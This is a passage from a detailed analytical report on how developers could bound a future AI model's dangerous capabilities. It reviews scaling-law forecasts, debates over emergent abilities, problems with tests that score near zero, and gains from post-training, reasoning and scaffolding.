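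The method also needs the target model's scores on standard benchmarks, and model B has none before it exists. The developer would first have to predict them from compute, using the trend in its own model family, which adds an error that the right-hand column does not include. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws do not apply directly to pretraining. The laws are better suited to predicting an existing model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheap ones.

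All of these methods predict a typical result. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate boundaries intended to lie above the scores of 98% of models at each level of compute. Each boundary is an S-shaped curve fitted to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of thousands of finished public models. For the hardest level of MATH, for example, the curve is at 54% at 10^24 operations.

To test the curves, the team divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted a boundary to each of the first three, and checked each boundary against models from the following period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 points of the intended 98%. A 2-point shortfall would still double the share of models scoring above the boundary, from the intended 2% to 4%. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across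 the benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

The mathematics boundary shifted over time. In a separate fit, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. Their main test compared old and new models only at levels of compute that both groups covered, so it provides little evidence about a model ten times larger than any in the sample.

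### Tests without a stable curve

Accurate predictions on a chosen set of benchmarks don't show how many other tests are as predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues, whose loss forecasts came within 0.7%. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped.

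The 39% figure counts curve shapes, not failed forecasts. The models were also small by current standards, and some of the tasks may have been too hard for them. A developer whose models already score well above chance could reasonably expect better than 39%. But the low figure seems more relevant to a developer testing for dangerous abilities, whose models often score near the bottom of the scale.

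Lourie and colleagues also showed that the text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of questions about a passage. At a given loss, the RedPajama models scored higher than the C4 models when they measured loss on C4, but lower when they measured the same models' loss on computer code. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, the two groups followed the same curve with one choice of text and separate curves with the other. A developer that changes its training data between A and B could therefore conclude that the new data is worse for a dangerous skill when it is better, and underestimate B.

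Small details of the test matter too. Another research team had trained its own models on some of the same data and tested them on ten of the same tasks, three of which showed different trends in the two studies. CommonsenseQA scores, for instance, rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The two studies used versions of CommonsenseQA that differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

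Multiple-choice tests have a specific weakness. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) traces the calculation of a score step by step for five model families and twelve benchmarks.

1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer out of everything it could write next.
2. The evaluator discards everything except the listed choices and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
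3. The model gets the point if the correct choice has the highest probability.

The first quantity follows compute closely. On about 90% of ARC Challenge questions, the correlation between compute and the logarithm of this probability was above 0.75. After rescaling, the correlation was that high on only about 40% of questions, and the last step weakened it further.

This happens because the score also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it divides the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model scores the point. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, it scores nothing. A larger model can therefore have a lower task loss than a small one and still do worse on a question. If the small model gives the right answer 0.3 and each wrong answer 0.1,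 it scores the point. If the larger model gives the right answer 0.4 and one wrong answer 0.5, it doesn't.

Such shifts do not cancel out over a long test. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer, so the effect depends on the question. A full forecast would require predicting the probability of every wrong answer to every question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found some reason for optimism, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to rise together as compute increased. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

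Tests in which the model writes its own answer don't have this problem, which may be one reason the GPT-4 coding forecast worked. But low pass rates are a problem again on these tests.

### Few tasks, long tasks and scores near zero

The research benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of short questions, and many of the models answer a fair share of them correctly. A test of dangerous abilities may have only a few dozen tasks that each take an agent hours, and the current model may fail nearly all of them.

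When a test has few tasks, the starting point for extrapolation is itself uncertain. If model A solves 50 tasks out of 1,000, its true success rate on tasks of that kind is probably between 3.7% and 6.5% (a 95% confidence interval). If it solves 1 out of 20, the score is still 5%, but the interval runs from 0.1% to 25%, which includes the threshold and makes a 2-point error in the scaling curve minor by comparison. Even a score of 0 out of 20 would not rule out a true rate of 20% with 99% confidence.

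Repeated attempts can make low scores more informative, as in OpenAI's forecast, but they take a lot of computing time on long tasks. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, the developer needs several thousand attempts to estimate its pass rate. This is routine for a short programming problem, but if each attempt takes an hour, 10,000 attempts at a single task take more than a year of running time, although a developer can run many at once.

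Another approach is to make the tasks easier by a controlled amount. *Hinted Scaling Laws* gives small models part of the solution, so that they get some answers right on tests where they would otherwise score zero. It fits one curve to the scores across all hint levels and model sizes, then extrapolates to a larger model with no hints. The developer needs a worked solution for each task to create the hints. The method also assumes that a model's success with hints predicts a larger model's success without them. This assumption may fail for long tasks, which may be hard mainly because the model has to find the first steps by itself.

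## Can an ability appear in a larger model without any sign in a smaller one?

Every method of forecasting scores needs some successes to extrapolate from, so a developer whose small models always fail a task can't forecast how a larger one will score on it. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities really appear in larger models without any sign in smaller ones, or whether the tests are just too coarse to detect the smaller models' progress.

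In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples from published results. In a typical case, models do no better than guessing over a wide range of training compute, and then a larger one does much better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer scored at chance, while some trained with 3 to 5×10^23 scored well above it.

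Word in Context, a test of word meaning, is the most instructive case. GPT-3, trained with about 3×10^23 operations, scored at chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google then scaled its PaLM model from about GPT-3's compute to roughly ten times as much, and the score jumped without either of the changes GPT-3's developers had proposed. The step from model A to model B is also roughly tenfold.

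Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in methods for eliciting a model's abilities. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, beat ordinary prompting on math problems only in models trained with about 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning on written instructions worsened the performance of models trained with 7×10^21 operations but improved it at 10^23. A developer may therefore try an elicitation method on model A, see no benefit, and drop it, even though it would work on model B.

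### The reply that scoring creates the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with size. If the test gives credit only when all five tokens of an answer are correct, the score is roughly the fifth power of that chance. The score stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply, even though the chance of getting each token right has no sudden jump. A small test set exaggerates the effect, because a model with a very low success rate may get no answers right and score zero.

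"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether apparent jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored. When it rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to two kinds of arithmetic problem by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. When it kept the original all-or-nothing scoring but generated more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. The paper also produced new "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, for example by giving credit only when a network labelled every image in a set correctly.

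Schaeffer and colleagues said that the emergent abilities reported so far were probably artefacts of measurement, though they explicitly did not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, wrote that the result could perhaps put the worry about unpredictable abilities "to bed", but Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think it fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

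### Why smooth progress can still be dangerous

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If the steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, its chance of completing the task is its chance of completing one step, raised to the tenth power.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When a model's success rate on individual steps improves gradually from 70% to 90%, its success rate on whole tasks can rise from nearly zero to a third. Schaeffer and colleagues would call the whole-task score misleading, and it is misleading as a description of the model's internal progress. For a safety threshold, though, it is often the right score, because the harm depends on the whole task. An attacker who completes seven of the ten steps needed to break into a network has usually not broken in, so a steep rise in whole-task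 success is a real increase in danger.

In the running example, if the dangerous tasks have ten steps each, the same arithmetic means that model A's 5% success rate corresponds to 74% success per step, and the 20% threshold corresponds to 85%. Model B would therefore reach the threshold with an improvement of 11 percentage points per step over model A.

The scoring argument suggests scoring the steps separately and extrapolating those scores instead. This works if evaluators know what the steps are and the model has to follow them. It also relies on the independence assumption, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false for the tokens in an answer. An agent that notices its mistakes and goes back to fix them will finish more often than the tenth power implies.

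### Jumps that survive finer scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for jumps that do not depend on strict scoring. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, tested their checkpoints on twelve benchmarks, and plotted scores against pretraining loss rather than size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. The team also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens. These remained close to chance on the same four benchmarks, so a developer with only those models would have had no trend to extrapolate.

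To test the scoring explanation, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct answer stayed flat and then rose at the same threshold. The Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than the 0.75 a model can get by giving all four options equal probability. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to show that jumps disappear, but Du and colleagues argue that a better score can just mean the model has become less confident in wrong answers.

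Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found that jumps persisted on MMLU and CommonsenseQA under a continuous measure based on probability. The evidence that some abilities start abruptly seems fairly strong for these benchmarks, but it covers few benchmarks. Researchers have not reached agreement, and as recently as October 2026 the overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) described the suddenness as contested.

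Developers can forecast loss well, so if they knew a loss threshold in advance, they could work out whether a planned run would cross it. But Du and colleagues found their threshold by training models past it, and their figure of 2.2 does not apply to models trained on other text, whose losses are not directly comparable. They add that larger models may or may not have further thresholds.

### Why earlier data cannot locate a break

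A sharp change of trend is hard to foresee for a mathematical reason. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe scaling curves as a series of power laws joined at "breaks", where the slope changes. With one break, and leaving out the floor, their formula is

y = b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

- y is the error, and x is whatever the developer is scaling up, such as compute or data.
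- b and c₀ set the height and slope of the curve before the break.
- d is the value of x at which the break occurs.
- c₁ is how much steeper the curve becomes after the break.
- f sets how gradual the break is. A small f means a sharp one.

Only the last factor depends on the break. Suppose c₁ is 1 and f is 0.1. At half the scale of the break, (x/d)^(1/f) is 0.5^10, or about 0.001, and the factor lowers the error by only 0.01%. No realistic experiment could detect that. At twice the scale of the break, the same factor cuts the error in half. With a gradual break (f = 1), the error at half the scale of the break is already a third below the old trend, so the developer has some warning. To set a bound, the developer therefore needs to know how sharp the break is, but can't learn this from data collected well before a sharp break.

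Caballero and colleagues fitted a formula to the learning curve of a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. The curve had a sharp break at about 415 training examples. Although they averaged each point over more than 1,000 runs, they could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed points up to about 415. On a standard set of language tasks, their formula gave the best extrapolation of five formulas in 75% of cases. But they conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the largest run.

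### When scores fall before they rise

An average can also stay flat because opposite trends cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, evaluated 56 models on MMLU, grouped the questions by how badly small models did on them, and measured the probability of the correct answer in each group. On the hardest questions, performance first got worse with scale and then improved, in a U shape. On the easiest, it improved, got worse, and then improved again. These trends roughly cancelled out in the average until performance on the easy questions began to improve for the second time. At about that point, the overall score rose sharply. Six benchmarks showed versions of this pattern.

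One of the hard questions is where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models tended to miss the negation and favor the answer to the opposite question. A somewhat better model can assign a higher probability to that wrong answer, until it is good enough to handle the negation. OpenAI reported a similar case on the Hindsight Neglect task, where GPT-4 reversed a decline in performance. So a developer should not be reassured when a dangerous skill gets worse from one model to the next.

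Wu and Lo used the pattern to forecast the jump. They fitted separate curves to results on the easy and hard questions using only models from before the jump, averaged the two, and converted the result into accuracy. This predicted the later rise on three benchmarks better than an ordinary S-shaped curve did. However, they located the jump by eye before choosing which models to include, and picked the shapes of the curves to match the pattern they had seen, neither of which a developer can do before reaching the jump.

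### Luck in the training run

Newer work suggests that part of the suddenness is chance. A training run depends on a random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of its data, and researchers usually train only one large model per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but performance for a single seed could climb smoothly or jump suddenly from one size to the next, depending on the seed.

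The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring did not create them. Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in real language models. They erased the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5, a public model, and retrained it 80 times with different random values on a mix of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mix was MMLU, some copies of the 500-million-parameter version relearned to answer multiple-choice questions, while others stayed near zero. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about chance or better. This is indirect evidence about large training runs, because the original models already had the ability.

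*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities also appear abruptly during training, at points that depend on the initial weights. Each ability appeared when the model learned a particular attention pattern, a rule for which earlier words to draw on. Copying the learned pattern into an earlier checkpoint produced the ability there too. Larger models learned the patterns sooner and in more runs.

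If this holds for dangerous skills, model A's failure may partly reflect an unlucky run, and the same recipe at the same size might have succeeded with another seed. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, a few models succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did. A developer might therefore see an ability early by training many small models from different seeds and looking at the best of them instead of the average, though nobody can afford to do this with models the size of A.

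A known precursor inside the network could also give advance warning of an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds and watched for an internal component that attends to the previous word. Its appearance predicted when each model would learn to continue repeated patterns, typically about 15% of the training run in advance. But in a specially designed language where the component was useful for other reasons, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the model could not learn the skill. A stricter rule that combined the component with other signs of the mechanism avoided these false alarms. The method requires knowing how the ability works inside the network, and no such account exists for an ability such as planning a cyberattack.

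### Measuring very rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured very low pass rates by having a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. With this method, called PassUntil, they found steadily rising pass rates on the order of one in 100,000, where an ordinary test would have shown zero.

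They fitted these rates with nearly the same formula that OpenAI used for GPT-4's coding forecast. They used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They trained two series of models on different data. The table shows their most refined method, which fits each problem separately and uses the model's loss on reference answers to help with the hardest ones.

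| Test | Actual pass rate | Predicted | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 5.99% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 4.40% | 3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.352% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The paper's headline figure, 0.05%, is the smallest of the four errors. Even the largest is small for an ability that an ordinary test could barely detect, and Emoji Movie (naming a film from a string of emojis) was a standard example of emergence. But the extrapolation was short. At 20 tokens per parameter, the target model took only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The 2025 backtest by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, which also gave models many attempts per problem, suggests that extrapolation can extend further, to about two orders of magnitude.

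Hu and colleagues also found tasks that their formula could not describe. They tested eight tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual rule from a few examples. On five, the pass rate rose faster and faster relative to the formula, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the cap, so the curves were incomplete. Extrapolating from the small models would have underestimated the large ones on the five accelerating tasks, and underestimating is the dangerous error when bounding a model's capabilities.

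The ten-step calculation does not explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step of a task follows their formula, success on the whole task slows down relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve that assumes two mechanisms fitted the data well, but they fitted it after the fact and did not use it to make predictions. If they are right, a developer could measure today's pass rates perfectly and still miss a mechanism that has barely begun to contribute.

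Besides taking a lot of compute on long tasks, mass sampling requires a quick automatic check of each answer. It also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses make it hard to detect real ability.

### Fine-tuning small models to find the starting point

Snell and colleagues took a different approach to models that score at chance. They noticed that fine-tuning a model on a task made the ability appear at a weaker stage of pretraining, and that more fine-tuning data moved the starting point earlier still. They turned this into a forecast:

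1. Take a series of checkpoints from a small model, all of which are at chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of training data for the task, and test them.
3. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, and fit a curve to these starting points.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a larger model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

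The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, a public model, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They counted a prediction as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true starting point. They left out the later checkpoints to test how far ahead the method worked.

| Test | Furthest successful forecast, as a multiple of compute |
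|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

None of these reaches the tenfold scale-up from model A to model B. A developer who split the increase into two steps of about 3.2 times each would be within range for the first two tests but not the others. The tolerance is also too generous for this scale-up. The constants of Hoffmann and colleagues imply that the loss falls by only 0.04 nats from A to B, so an error of 0.1 nats would make the forecast useless. With all the checkpoints included, Snell and colleagues came well within the tolerance on every test, but they used much smaller models, for which a given increase in compute lowers the loss by more.

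One research team used fine-tuning to predict when larger models would begin to solve problems from APPS, a hard programming benchmark. The three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of the problems. After fine-tuning them, the team predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. They also doubt that this method works as well for agents, which must combine many skills, and they do not know why fine-tuning changes the point at which an ability appears.

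### What a score near zero leaves open

Who is right about emergence matters less for a capability bound than one might expect. Suppose three developers each give their current model a test of 20 ten-step tasks. The models differ in how often they get a single step right, and each developer plans a tenfold scale-up. The scores in the last column follow the formula from Krajewski and colleagues with an exponent of 0.3, which is within the range researchers have found on other tests.

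| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Expected successes in 20 tasks | Whole-task success after the scale-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02 | 3% |
| 70% | 3% | 0.6 | 17% |

All three models will most likely score zero. One developer's next model will still be harmless, while another's will come close to the 20% threshold, without any break or hidden mechanism. If sudden gains are artefacts of scoring, this is how they happen. The score of zero gives no warning of a sudden gain, whether the gain is an artefact or truly abrupt.

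A finer measure separates the three cases. The developer can score individual steps of a task, sample enough attempts to catch rare successes, or fine-tune the model on similar tasks. If any of these shows progress, the developer has a trend to extrapolate and a reason to scale up in smaller increments. If none does, the evidence for a bound is stronger than a score of zero alone, but it covers at most the next few-fold increase in compute, and performance could still rise sharply within that range.

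## How much of a new model's ability comes from something other than pretraining compute?

Most methods for forecasting scores assume that the larger model differs from the smaller ones only in scale, but developers usually make other changes between generations. They improve the data and architecture, run more reinforcement learning, connect the model to better tools and let it compute for longer before answering. Each of these can raise a test score without any extra pretraining compute. If model B scored 25% on the dangerous tasks, much of its gain over model A's 5% might come from these changes rather than from the tenfold scale-up.

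Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness (the software that connects the model to tools) lets it apply the knowledge. A developer can therefore get a much stronger system without changing the pretrained model.

### More ability from the same compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better pretraining methods raise effective compute about sixfold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the yearly gain at several-fold, possibly tenfold or more. Epoch AI also warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

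Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used new training runs to measure the gains from better data and better model designs. They took a published model design and a public collection of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two, using at most 10^19 operations per model. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not a fair comparison between models trained on different text. Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

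That is far below sixfold, and the small size of the runs may be part of the reason. Patel and Han suggest that new designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and small runs can't show this benefit. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* similarly reports that efficiency gains from new algorithms grow with scale. Gains from better data may instead shrink with scale, because small models have little capacity and need carefully selected text, while large ones can absorb almost anything useful. A developer who measures a new recipe's advantage on small models could therefore underestimate or overestimate it for model B.

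The choice of estimate makes a large difference over a whole generation. If training compute grows fourfold a year, B comes about 20 months after A.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | B's effective compute, as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 29 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 200 |
| 10-fold (high end for Epoch AI) | 460 |

In the last two rows, the effective scale-up is more than two orders of magnitude, the distance at which forecasts became unreliable in the backtest by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues. The comparison is loose because that backtest used only one training recipe. But a developer who calls B a tenfold step is probably understating the scale-up.

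Some developers have advanced without very large runs. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's statement that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that pushed the frontier of capability. Model B would use three times as much. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A reply there points out that the company's strongest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

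### OpenAI's loss history

In November 2026, Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out set of code from OpenAI's codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 40%, and 0.76 means 47%.

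Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, so they estimate a sevenfold acceleration. The second line covers less than a year. Other ways of fitting the trend give estimates from fourfold to tenfold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

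Part of the break could be a measurement problem. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. But the change came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026. The post also mentions that the held-out set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact.

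Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* by taking the base models (the versions that come out of pretraining) of 19 reasoning models with public weights and measuring their loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix. The three measures correlated strongly, and the study's main result hardly depended on which one Ivanov used. This seems to weaken Ord's objection, although the sample included none of OpenAI's closed models.

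If the break is real, it may still be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by solving its technical problems, applying two years of accumulated research at once, and using spare compute for larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but says that others should have to beat it.

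The data before the break fit that account well. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss kept falling through the same period, and its acceleration in 2026 is less distinct. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Catching up may not be the full explanation, however. Pachocki expects another wave of fundamental pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news.

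OpenAI itself may have expected the drop, since a better recipe should have lowered the loss of its small test models too. But even new small runs provide little information about what happens after pretraining.

### Equal loss, very different ability

Comparing models across many tests requires a common scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score per model, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. It relies on item response theory, a method that places models and tests on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a closely related index of mathematical ability:

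P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- P is the chance that the model answers a question correctly.
- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.
- a is the question's discrimination, meaning how steeply success rises with ability.

A program looks for the model abilities and test difficulties that best match all the known results, so a model can get a score without taking every test. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other model is scored relative to those two.

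Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks and is not directly comparable with the public one. Kaplan compared scores from this version with OpenAI's published losses. The table uses the figures Faisal reports.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
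| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but different scores, though with a smaller spread (130, 133 and 140).

Suppose the test of dangerous tasks behaves like one question type with a discrimination of 0.1 per index point. (This number is invented, and a real test could be steeper or flatter.) A gain of 15.5 points, the distance from GPT-4o to o1, would raise model A's score from 5% to the 20% threshold, and a gain of 22 points, the distance from GPT-4o to o3, would raise it to 32%. A developer watching only pretraining loss would see no change in either case.

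According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates a lower bound on its capabilities, but not an upper bound. GPT-4.5's low loss made it a strong model even without the reinforcement learning that o3 received. But GPT-4o's loss did not indicate how capable post-training could make a model with the same loss. This is also a problem for proposals to limit AI development by capping loss.

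Ivanov used the 19 open models to estimate how quickly ability usually rises when loss stays fixed, which four models from one company can't show. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A simple formula predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, and accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress came from something other than lower loss.

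At 6.9 points a year, 20 months would add 11.5 points. With the invented discrimination of 0.1, model A's 5% would become 14% even if B had the same loss as A. If the earlier forecast of 12% for B counted only the effect of more pretraining compute, the two effects together would take B to about 30%. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models. Still, a bound that leaves out post-training could easily miss half of the average expected growth, and growth would be larger in a bad case.

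### Reinforcement learning, longer answers and better tools

The gap between GPT-4o and o3 reflects the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Epoch AI found that after the first of these models appeared in September 2024, the top ECI score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning.

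Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was general by fitting eight curves to each of four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted later data. The evidence for acceleration was strong on three of the measures, which were the ECI, the mathematics index, and METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time). On these three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Epoch AI could not say how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because developers also had their models use more computation when answering, and the two changes arrived within a few months of each other.

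The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not directed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted settings, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so training can reward correct work at scale.

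Post-training may improve some dangerous abilities more than others. Reinforcement learning could improve hacking quickly, because a program can check whether an attack on a computer system worked. A plan for making a biological weapon is much harder to check. A single allowance for post-training gains would therefore probably be too small for some dangerous abilities.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect longer reasoning at all. overfeed.news reports OpenAI's statement that writing out a chain of thought does not reduce the model's perplexity. METR's researchers think this may explain why, in the 2026 data, neither the ECI nor METR's own index (described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) accelerated when OpenAI's loss fell. Both should have accelerated if the fall in loss had translated directly into ability.

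According to Techkoll's summary, the researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in this skill could have raised scores while loss stayed nearly flat, and pretraining could then have contributed a larger share of the gains in 2026. METR published the idea in a research note that had less review than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, the indices have risen steadily even though progress in both pretraining and the use of output tokens has been uneven, and they could rise much faster in a year when both improve a lot.

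More computation can raise a model's score without further training. Suppose that model A has a 5% chance of completing each dangerous task, and that a program runs it five times and keeps any attempt that succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, which is above the threshold. This works only if the program can recognise a success and failures are partly random. If model A always completes the same 5% of tasks and always fails the others, more attempts won't raise its score.

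Tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model take actions, keep notes and work in a loop, can also improve after training has finished. The WeirdML result is weak evidence that they matter, since the measure that didn't use tools was also the one that showed no acceleration. But reinforcement learning's narrow focus could equally explain the lack of acceleration. For model B, the harder problem is that someone, possibly outside the company, may build better scaffolding months after the developer set its bound.

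### Claude Mythos Preview

A jump in Anthropic's results shows how hard it can be to separate these sources. In April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the index scores of its eight previous leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a rise of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that rate.

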